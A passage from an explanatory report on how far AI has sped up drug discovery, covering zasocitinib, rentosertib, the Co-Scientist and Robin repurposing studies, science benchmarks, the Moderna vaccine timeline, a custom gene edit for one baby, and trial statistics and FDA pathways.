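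ΔΔG = ΔG(in the protein) − ΔG(in water)

A result of −1.4 kilocalories per mole means B should bind about ten times as tightly as A. Chemists can run the calculation on many variants of a molecule and make only the most promising. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes the project as the first large-scale use of the method in drug discovery. In laboratory tests, zasocitinib was over a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the related enzymes.

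Takeda later bought the drug, which Gardner (2026) values at $4 billion in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. After a phase 2b trial in 259 adults, Takeda ran two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants across 21 countries. It announced on 18 December 2025 that both had succeeded (AJMC, *Zasocitinib Hits Phase 3 End Points in Plaque Psoriasis*, 2025).

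Takeda (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 71.4% of patients on zasocitinib in one trial and 69.2% in the other had clear or almost clear skin. The figures were 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo, and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. Among patients who had responded well by week 40 and stayed on the drug, more than 90% still had that response at week 60. Effects this large, in 1,801 people, leave little doubt that the drug works.

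Side effects were also more common with zasocitinib. Over the first 16 weeks, 62.1% of patients on it had an adverse event, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on apremilast. Serious events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, less than 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. Respiratory infections and acne were among the most common complaints.

In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA has begun a priority review, which is faster than a standard review, and should decide by mid-March 2027.

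Approval wouldn't guarantee wide use. Bristol Myers Squibb expected Sotyktu to be a blockbuster, but the drug's worldwide sales in 2025, three years after launch, were only $291 million.

### Has AI produced a drug?

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, some people will probably call it the first AI-designed drug to reach the market. Whether they are right depends on what counts as AI. Free energy perturbation calculates the forces between atoms from physics, whereas what most people now call AI learns patterns from data. Schrödinger describes the work on zasocitinib as physics-based. But Graham Heap, the Takeda vice president in charge of the drug, told Dermatology Times that "artificial intelligence" had increased the number of compounds researchers could design and screen.

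Calling any computer-aided design AI would make the milestone much older, since chemists have used computer models of proteins to design drugs for decades.

Moderna makes a different version of its cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, for each patient. It compares the DNA of the patient's tumour with that of healthy tissue, and an algorithm picks the mutations most likely to provoke an immune attack. The vaccine contains genetic instructions for those mutations, and patients receive it along with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda. In 2026, Moderna and Merck announced that a phase 3 trial in melanoma had met its endpoints for keeping the cancer from returning and from spreading to distant parts of the body.

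In this trial, an algorithm chooses the targets, but people invented the vaccine technology and the method of treatment. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but describes it more as a way to make decisions for individual patients than as a way to develop drugs.

| Drug | How the target was chosen | How the molecule was designed | Status in December 2026 |
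|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | AI ranking, within limits that researchers set | Generative AI, then laboratory rounds | In phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Genetics and immunology | Physics-based simulation | Under FDA review |
| Intismeran autogene | Algorithm, for each patient | Follows from the chosen targets | Phase 3 endpoints met |

Insilico prefers a strict definition, in which AI must find both a new target and a new molecule. This definition favours rentosertib, but it is also the most useful one for judging whether AI can find new ways to treat disease. By this definition, AI has produced a candidate with encouraging early data but no proof yet that it works. Zasocitinib is better evidence that computation can improve a molecule when biologists already know the target.

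### Success rates so far

The Boston Consulting Group put the success rates of AI-discovered drugs at 80–90% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2 (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), but the samples were small, especially for phase 2. If 21 out of 24 drugs pass phase 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 97%, so even the low end is above the usual phase 1 rate of 47% to 60%. But if four out of ten pass phase 2, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which is compatible with AI having doubled the phase 2 success rate or having made it much worse.

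Which drugs researchers count also matters. Companies decide whether to call a drug AI-discovered, and they may be less willing to do so after it fails. Many of these drugs act on well-known targets, so a fair comparison would be with conventional drugs that act on similar targets.

"Success" usually means that a drug moved on to the next phase, which is partly a business decision. A small company with one leading drug has strong reasons to advance it. Rentosertib would count as a phase 2 success by this measure, although its trial could not show that the drug worked.

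The IQVIA Institute's 2026 figures show the same pattern and allow a somewhat better comparison, because they cover both AI-enabled programmes and similar ones without AI. A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to Primack and Rychlewski. The review attributes this to a shortage of good data about cells, since much of the existing data is too sparse or messy for AI to learn from.

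Even if success rates in later phases stayed the same, raising the phase 1 rate from its 2000–2018 level of 60% to 85% would increase the share of drugs that reach approval from 12.5% to about 18%.

### Drug companies report faster early work

In November 2026, Reuters reported that AI had cut by up to half the time some large drug companies need to produce new molecules and move them into trials, according to the companies' own scientists. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reprints the story.

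Novartis said its average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate had fallen from three years to 18–24 months. Novo Nordisk said it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, that reduces 64 weeks of work to about 12. Sanofi was more cautious, expecting AI to shorten early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five.

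These are the companies' own figures, and nobody has compared them with similar projects that didn't use AI. But they come from several competitors and are consistent with what Insilico says about its own projects, which now reach a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, after making only 60 to 200 molecules each.

The saving is small compared with the whole process. Going from three years to 18 months saves a year and a half, while the trials that follow usually take eight to ten years. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped to compile a list of AI-enabled drugs, told Reuters that he doesn't expect them to win approval any faster, because of bottlenecks in human trials and at regulators. (Proposals to speed up approval come up again with the COVID-19 vaccines.)

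Faster discovery had not led to a surge in trials by early 2026 either. Haque and colleagues counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing in March, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most were in early stages. Haque expects a sharp rise over the next one to three years.

### Would more candidates mean more medicines?

Bruce Booth, who invests in biotechnology start-ups, thinks such a rise could make the industry less productive for the next three to five years. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his argument. AI lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company, but it works best on targets and types of molecule that scientists already know well, so many teams pursue the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets.

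All of these programmes need safety testing, manufacturing and patients. If 800 of them reached phase 2, with the usual 235 patients per trial, they would need 188,000 volunteers for just eight targets. Booth expects many of the resulting drugs to lose out to existing treatments. He accepts that patients could benefit from the competition but expects investors as a whole to earn less.

David Pearlman, who writes about AI and drug discovery, thinks the problem would remain even if companies spread out to new targets. In his view, the industry has always had enough ideas, but it usually doesn't learn until phase 2 whether acting on a given target will help a patient. A better-designed molecule doesn't make the hypothesis about the disease more likely to be true, and AI has little data on the human body for predicting whether it is.

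Developing another drug for a crowded target can waste investors' money, but it can still give patients a better treatment, as zasocitinib did. Its target already had a drug, and more than twice as many patients had completely clear skin on zasocitinib as on the older drug.

Zasocitinib is less of an answer to Pearlman, because biologists already had good reason to think blocking TYK2 would help. A partial answer comes from Sanofi, which says an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma drug, and saved at least a year. If others can do the same, AI could shorten the trials themselves and free patients and clinics for trials of other drugs. But this is one company's account of one drug, and skipping a study doesn't make a drug more likely to work.

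A full answer to Pearlman would require AI to get better at choosing targets, so that more of its drugs pass phase 2. The data so far show no such improvement, but they hardly test the idea, because most of the drugs use AI only to design molecules for familiar targets. AI chose rentosertib's target, so if its phase 3 trial succeeds, that will be the first strong evidence that AI can pick a target that helps patients. Measuring how often AI picks well would take results from many such drugs.

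## General-purpose AI models that propose treatments

Insilico built its software to find drug targets. General-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, can suggest treatments as well as answer exam questions and write code. They now outscore experts on some science exams, and researchers have begun to test their proposed treatments in the laboratory. Two systems built on such models, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, have picked out existing drugs that had the intended effect in human cells. Neither group's papers include results from patients.

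### What the science exams ask

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions that experts with doctorates wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, below the experts' 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. GPQA is now close to saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

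FutureHouse's ProtocolQA is closer to laboratory work. A typical question describes a flawed procedure and asks which change would fix it. The test is also multiple-choice, so a model only has to recognise the right correction.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote FrontierScience to be harder. The questions in its Olympiad half have short answers that a computer can check. In one biology question, cells treated with a drug make a shorter version of a gene's RNA than expected, and a second drug mostly restores the full length. The candidate has to name what caused the change, which is the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene.

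The problems in the Research half would each take a scientist at least three to five hours. Each is marked out of 10, with credit for steps in the reasoning as well as for the conclusion, and seven points count as a pass. Another language model, GPT-5, marks the answers. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research ones. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so both figures are probably out of date. The scores were also somewhat low by design, because the question writers dropped or changed problems that OpenAI's own models could already solve.

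Even the Research problems have answers that their authors knew in advance. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) reasonably describes such tests as measuring demanding prerequisites for research. Nobody knows in advance which existing drug will slow a leukaemia, so researchers have to test a model's suggestions in the laboratory.

### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025 as the AI co-scientist, gives different jobs to several copies of Gemini 2.0. After a scientist enters a research goal, one copy drafts hypotheses and another criticises them using web searches. A third compares the hypotheses in pairs and rates them much as chess players are rated, and a fourth improves the best ones before the next round.

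The ratings rise the longer Co-Scientist runs, but the system assigns them itself. Its lead was narrower when experts ranked its output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 research problems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026). The system worked from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists reviewed its top 30 suggestions and chose five to test, favouring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells.

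The strongest result was for binimetinib, a melanoma drug. It halved cell viability in three of the four leukaemia cell lines at a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). Halving the viability of a comparison line of non-leukaemia cells took a much higher concentration.

However, doctors had already tried binimetinib in leukaemia patients. In a phase 2 trial, it did little on its own for people whose cancer had resisted or returned after many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist instead proposed giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment. But when they later asked the system which patients the drug would suit, it picked frail people who had already had many treatments, much like those in the trial.

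For a second test, the researchers asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback. Experts again chose which suggestions to test, and only one of their three choices, KIRA6, had much effect. The table shows the concentration that halved the viability of each kind of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
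|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, but in two of the four leukaemia lines, harming the cancer cells took far more KIRA6 than harming the control cells. KIRA6 is also a research compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the main advantage of an existing drug. Other scientists had already studied its target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist's own assessment included this earlier work and rated the idea as moderately new.

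The paper reports no comparison with drugs that oncologists picked without the system, or with drugs picked at random. Many substances harm cancer cells in a dish, so it is hard to say how good a result three out of five is. When the paper came out in May 2026, the candidates still needed rigorous preclinical and clinical tests, according to Nature Asia.

### Three picks against two in liver fibrosis

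A study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, compared Co-Scientist's choices of drug targets with a scientist's. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, had already decided to look at drugs that change how cells package and read their DNA. Co-Scientist suggested three targets for such drugs, and Peltz chose two others from the literature.

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny clumps of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They added a protein that triggers scarring and measured the glow of cells engineered to light up when they make collagen. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked the scarring without poisoning the tissue. A drug against the third didn't work and was toxic. Drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't reduce scarring.

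This is the most direct comparison between model and scientist in the published work on either system, but it covers only five targets. If two of the five work, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck alone is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%.

One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which the FDA has approved for cancer. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that the drug blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The 91% refers to changes in how the cells package their DNA, not to the scarring itself.

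Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier studies in which it reduced liver scarring in rodents. Drugs against one of Peltz's targets had also worked in two mouse models before failing in the organoids, and only a human trial could show which result was misleading. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. Google DeepMind's May 2026 account mentions no trial in patients.

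### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, designed Robin to analyse experiments as well as propose them. Robin's first project was on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. About 90% of people with macular degeneration have the dry form, according to *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. The disease damages a layer of cells at the back of the eye that normally clear away worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells.

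The researchers gave Robin only the name of the disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe what followed:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten processes that might cause the disease. Its top-ranked plan was to help the damaged layer swallow more debris.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs and compounds.
3. A language model compared the candidates in pairs. Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, of which Robin sampled 300. It then gave each candidate a strength, s, chosen so that the chance of candidate A beating candidate B is about s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), and ranked them by strength.
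4. The researchers tested the top five and gave Robin the data. One compound, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more.
5. Robin used these results to suggest more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma and which acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632.

Robin went through the 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026). The estimate for manual review is about an hour per paper.

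People picked the disease and did all the laboratory work. They used fluorescent beads instead of the eye-cell debris that Robin had proposed, because beads were easier to get. Specialists wrote the instructions that Robin needed to analyse the data reliably.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin calculated that treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a scientist who analysed the same experiment calculated 1.75 times as much. The scientist also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues say there was very little of it, so subtracting it doesn't explain the difference. The comparison with Y-27632 was also uneven, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration.

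Robin's data-analysis component scored 47.9% on a set of biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, which involve more steps of reasoning about biology. With scores this low, it makes sense for a person to repeat the analysis.

FutureHouse took two and a half months to go from the idea for Robin to submitting a paper. *Nature* published the work a year later, in May 2026. The published version adds tests in cells taken from human retinas and a second candidate, an experimental compound called KL001 (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, post updated May 2026). No trial of ripasudil for dry macular degeneration appears to have started by late 2026.

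The language models behind both papers were more than a year old by the time the papers appeared in *Nature*. Newer models may well propose better drugs, but neither paper tests whether a higher exam score leads to better proposals.

### Why an existing drug has a shorter path

A company that finds a new use for an approved drug doesn't have to design a molecule, and it already knows a lot about the drug's safety and how to make it. It can often start with a phase 2 trial. At the average speeds for 2000–2018, skipping the laboratory and animal tests and phase 1 would save about four years. Phase 2, phase 3 and FDA review would still take almost six.

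A drug entering phase 2 also has a better chance of approval, 21% (0.36 × 0.66 × 0.88) compared with 12.5% for one entering phase 1, based on success rates for the same period. But these are averages for all drugs, and a good safety record doesn't show whether a drug will work against a different disease.

A known safety record can also count against a drug. Cerivastatin, one of the three that worked in the first leukaemia test, was a cholesterol drug until Bayer, its maker, withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown. Vorinostat's side effects may be acceptable to someone with cancer but not to someone who would need to take it for years to protect their liver.

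Some early work may still be necessary, because ripasudil is an eye drop that acts at the front of the eye and macular degeneration affects cells at the back. Its developers would have to show that enough of the drug gets there, or find another way to deliver it and test whether that is safe. Companies also have little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that competitors can sell as a cheap generic.

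### Were the ideas already in the literature?

When FutureHouse announced Robin's result, some people on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both systems as "largely straightforward". These criticisms have some basis, since Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 helps human retinal cells swallow debris, and other researchers had suggested drugs of the same type for the wet form of macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form on the grounds that they help retinal cells swallow debris.

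Andrew White, one of Robin's creators, took the criticism as a good sign because it meant people found the idea believable. He added that the discovery would help patients however obvious it was, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. He is right that a treatment doesn't have to be surprising to be useful, but it is too early to say that this one will help patients.

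A new use for a drug can go unnoticed for years after the science behind it is published. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, but they took another ten years to discover that it can protect hearing, even though the benefit follows from the same mechanism. They found it by screening many drugs rather than by reasoning from what they knew. Ghareeb and colleagues list other new uses that came five to 22 years after the main insight was published. If a model can find such connections in an afternoon, it could remove years of delay, at least where the delay comes from nobody having the idea rather than from a lack of money for trials.

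Gaps in the literature may be a bigger problem than lack of novelty. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it has little access to failed experiments. A model could therefore recommend a drug that a company has already tried for the same disease and dropped without publishing the results.

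## COVID-19 vaccines and a custom gene edit: how fast testing and approval can go

If AI can suggest a treatment in an afternoon, most of the remaining wait is for testing and approval. Two recent cases, neither a product of advanced AI, show how short these stages can be. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation 342 days after the virus's sequence was published, and doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a custom gene edit after about six months of work.

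### From virus sequence to vaccine

Moderna, an American biotechnology company, makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. Its COVID-19 vaccine contains instructions for the spike protein on the virus's surface. The body's cells make the protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers needed only the virus's genetic sequence to design the vaccine.

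| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists' sequence of the virus becomes public | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose in phase 1 | 65 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins | 139 |
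| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first phase 3 result | 310 |
| 18 December | The FDA grants emergency authorisation | 342 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so an AI system that did it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

The phase 3 trial enrolled 30,420 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. By the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill with COVID-19, which gives an efficacy of 94.1%. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. Moderna received full approval on 31 January 2022, about two years after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

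### Why the vaccine was so fast

The vaccine could be designed quickly because most of the slow research had already been done, as with drugs against familiar targets. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a way to alter mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation. By 2017, NIH scientists and their collaborators had found two small changes to the spike protein of a related coronavirus, MERS, that hold it in the best shape for training the immune system. Moderna had also tested other mRNA vaccines in people.

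Moderna also ran stages in parallel. It began phase 1 while researchers were still testing whether the vaccine protected animals, and began phases 2 and 3 each before the previous phase had finished. It expanded production before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and the FDA reviewed data as they came in. This removed the idle time that normally separates trials.

When stages overlap, a product that fails loses a lot of money, and the US government took on much of that risk. It committed up to $955 million to develop Moderna's vaccine, and in August 2020 it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Some COVID-19 vaccines did fail, including both of Merck's, which the company gave up on after weak early results.

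Finally, infections were frequent. Moderna had planned to run its final analysis once 151 volunteers had fallen ill. The epidemic surged that autumn, and the trial had 196 cases within four months of starting. If COVID-19 had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to reach that many cases with the same volunteers.

Drug companies could overlap stages more often if somebody covered the losses. But about two thirds of drugs fail in phase 2, so a company that always started phase 3 early would spend most of its phase 3 money on drugs it would otherwise have dropped. Money also can't speed up trial results when a disease develops slowly. Even in the pandemic, the FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose.

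### A gene edit for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. People with this disease lack a working liver enzyme that helps remove ammonia, a waste product of digesting protein. The ammonia builds up and damages the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy.

Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru led a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania that set out to correct one of KJ's mutations, a single wrong letter of DNA. They used base editing, which changes one letter without cutting both strands. The treatment contains mRNA for an editing protein and a guide RNA that leads the protein to the mutation. Tiny fat droplets carry both to the liver.

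The team compared combinations of editor and guide in cells with KJ's mutation. They then tested the best one in mice with the same mutation, checked its safety in monkeys and looked for unwanted edits elsewhere in the genome. Meanwhile, several companies manufactured the treatment at their own risk, according to The Scientist's *FDA Proposes Speedy Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) gives six months as the total development time.

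The FDA gave permission in a week, under rules that let one seriously ill patient receive an unapproved treatment. KJ received a low first dose on 25 February 2025, at almost seven months old, and two larger doses in March and April.

The team could move this fast because they knew exactly what caused the disease, and base editors and fat droplets that reach the liver already existed. Waiting was also unusually risky. A treatment for a mild disease would have needed far more safety testing before anyone gave it to a baby.

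### What one patient can show

In the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of a drug that lowers ammonia. He went home in June 2025 after 307 days in hospital.

Without a comparison group, nobody can say exactly how much of KJ's improvement was due to the edit. Babies' needs change as they grow, and the doctors didn't take a liver sample, so they couldn't measure how many cells carried the correction. But a child with two faulty copies of this gene doesn't start making the enzyme unaided, so his improvement is stronger evidence that the edit worked than it would be in a disease that comes and goes.

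One patient provides much less evidence about safety. KJ had no serious side effects, but he would have had an even chance of avoiding them even if the treatment seriously harmed half of all patients. When none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n for large groups. That would be 1 in 5,000 for the roughly 15,000 people in Moderna's vaccine group, while the exact limit for a single patient is 95%.

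### Why most trials still take years

KJ's doctors could see changes within weeks. Many trials instead have to count events, such as heart attacks or deaths, that happen to only a few patients each year, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many occur.

Trial planners describe a drug's effect on such events with a hazard ratio (HR), which is the treated group's event rate divided by the control group's. An HR of 0.75 means the drug cuts the rate by a quarter. With two equal groups and d events in total, the uncertainty (standard error) in the natural logarithm of the HR is about 2/√d.

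To count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a result has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from no effect. To have a 90% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that. So ln HR, ignoring its sign, has to equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d. Solving for the number of events gives:

d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

A drug that cuts the rate by a quarter needs about 508 events, and one that halves it needs about 88.

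To convert events into years, suppose a trial has 4,000 patients, half of them treated, and 4% of the control group have an event each year. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5 lowers the rate to 2% in the treated group, so the trial produces 80 + 40 = 120 events a year. This ignores dropouts and the slow fall in the number of patients who haven't yet had an event.

| | HR 0.75 | HR 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
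| Events needed | 508 | 88 |
| Events per year | 140 | 120 |
| Years, if everyone joins on the first day | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Years, if patients join steadily over 16.3 months | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The last row uses the average enrolment time for 2025. With the stronger drug, the trial would have almost enough events by the time the last patient joined. The company could instead keep the 3.6 years of follow-up and enrol only about 800 patients.

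### Would better drugs make trials fast?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he was confusing a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Teslo, a geneticist by training, co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works to make trials easier to run.

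Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Drug tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict human responses unusually well. About 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare enough that a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

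The event formula supports Teslo on this point, because it doesn't include the chance that a drug works. A company certain that its drug cut fractures by a quarter would still need to record about 508 fractures in a trial to prove it.

The formula does include the size of the effect, which supports Amodei's argument. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicts that AI will produce drugs with larger effects, which will need smaller and cheaper trials. In the example above, the trial is almost three years shorter if the drug halves the rate instead of cutting it by a quarter. Teslo accepts that a trial can stop early when the benefit is overwhelming, but says this won't fix long development times in general.

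Even a drug with a large effect has to be tested for side effects. For drugs that people take for years, international guidelines call for treating about 1,500 people in total, including at least 100 for a full year. A drug meant to prevent dementia over a decade may also show no effect in the first year, or a large one that doesn't last.

An effective drug can also make the next trial slower. Suppose the drug that halved the event rate becomes standard treatment, and the control group's rate in the next trial falls from 4% to 2%. A trial of a new drug that halves the rate again would need the same 88 events, but collecting them would take twice as long.

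Moderna's vaccine took nine months from the first volunteer to authorisation, so Amodei's one year is possible. It's realistic when a treatment has a large effect on outcomes that occur quickly and somebody pays to overlap the trial phases. Teslo is right that the wait for outcomes would remain for most chronic diseases.

### What each would change

Amodei says drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI methods, so companies can use them as soon as they prove reliable. These methods might predict whether a drug is toxic without tests in several animal species, choose doses more accurately, or simulate part of a control group from existing data. He also wants faster approval for treatments that work unusually well.

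Teslo wants more small, early trials in people, and for them to start sooner. She argues that AI models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals and won't predict human results well until they have much more human data. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the organisers notify the regulator. In the United States, a company also has to apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Teslo says Australian sites can start trials about twice as fast, though this figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

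These proposals complement each other more than the argument suggests. Regulators would need to check simulated control groups and predicted doses against results in people before trusting them, and early trials would supply those results. Teslo's reform could also start immediately, while much of Amodei's proposal depends on methods that don't yet work well enough.

AI may also shorten clinical trials. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports that researchers at Tufts University found it could take months off tasks such as recruiting patients and interpreting data. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could cut the time drugs spend in trials by more than 20%, which would reduce eight to ten years to roughly six and a half to eight.

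### Surrogate endpoints that worked and failed

Amodei and Teslo both want more surrogate endpoints, so that fewer trials have to wait for slow outcomes.

One that worked is viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. In the 1990s, researchers showed that people with a higher viral load developed AIDS and died sooner, and that drugs that lowered it delayed both. Companies could then judge a drug after 24 or 48 weeks. Combinations that suppressed the virus came into wide use in 1996, and the US death rate from HIV fell by 47% the following year.

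In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because survivors who had many of them were more likely to die. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular heartbeats very effectively. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with a placebo in 1,498 patients. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. The irregular heartbeats were a sign of risk, but the drugs could also trigger more dangerous rhythms.

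A marker can therefore predict who will die and still be useless for judging a drug. Researchers have to show, across many trials, that treatments that improve the marker also improve the outcome. Even then, the link may not hold for a new type of drug. Bone density generally predicts fractures, but in a 1990 trial sodium fluoride raised density in the spine by 35% without reducing spinal fractures. Women taking it had three times as many fractures elsewhere as women on placebo.

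Validating a surrogate endpoint can take longer than a trial. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as one for osteoporosis drugs. She attributes the delay to data scattered among companies, little incentive to pay for work that would also help competitors, and a slow, unclear regulatory process, rather than to the science.

AI could help find patterns in data like these, but Transformer, an online publication about AI, points out that the data needed to validate a faster marker have to come from trials that run at today's speed.

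In December 2025, the FDA accepted its first AI tool for use in drug trials, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI for early-phase clinical trials* calls this a possible way forward for endpoints derived from AI. AIM-NASH scores signs of disease that pathologists already looked for. It can make the scores more consistent, but patients still have to take the drug long enough for their livers to change.

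The choice of endpoint also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA based about 92% of blood cancer approvals and about half of solid tumour approvals on surrogate endpoints. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay as they are, investment may shift from diseases of old age to diseases with quick endpoints.

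### Faster routes at the FDA in late 2026

KJ's treatment was legal for one patient, and the usual approval process makes little sense for a drug that only a few people can use. In November 2025, the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments, and the agency issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026.

Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company has to identify the specific abnormality that causes a disease and show that its treatment acts on it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The company also needs good records of what happens to untreated patients, evidence that the treatment reached its target, and signs that patients improved. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on Plausible Mechanism Framework* explains that the pathway is for severe diseases with a known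 genetic cause and too few patients for a randomised trial. Cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease mostly don't qualify, because they rarely have a single cause and have enough patients for ordinary trials.

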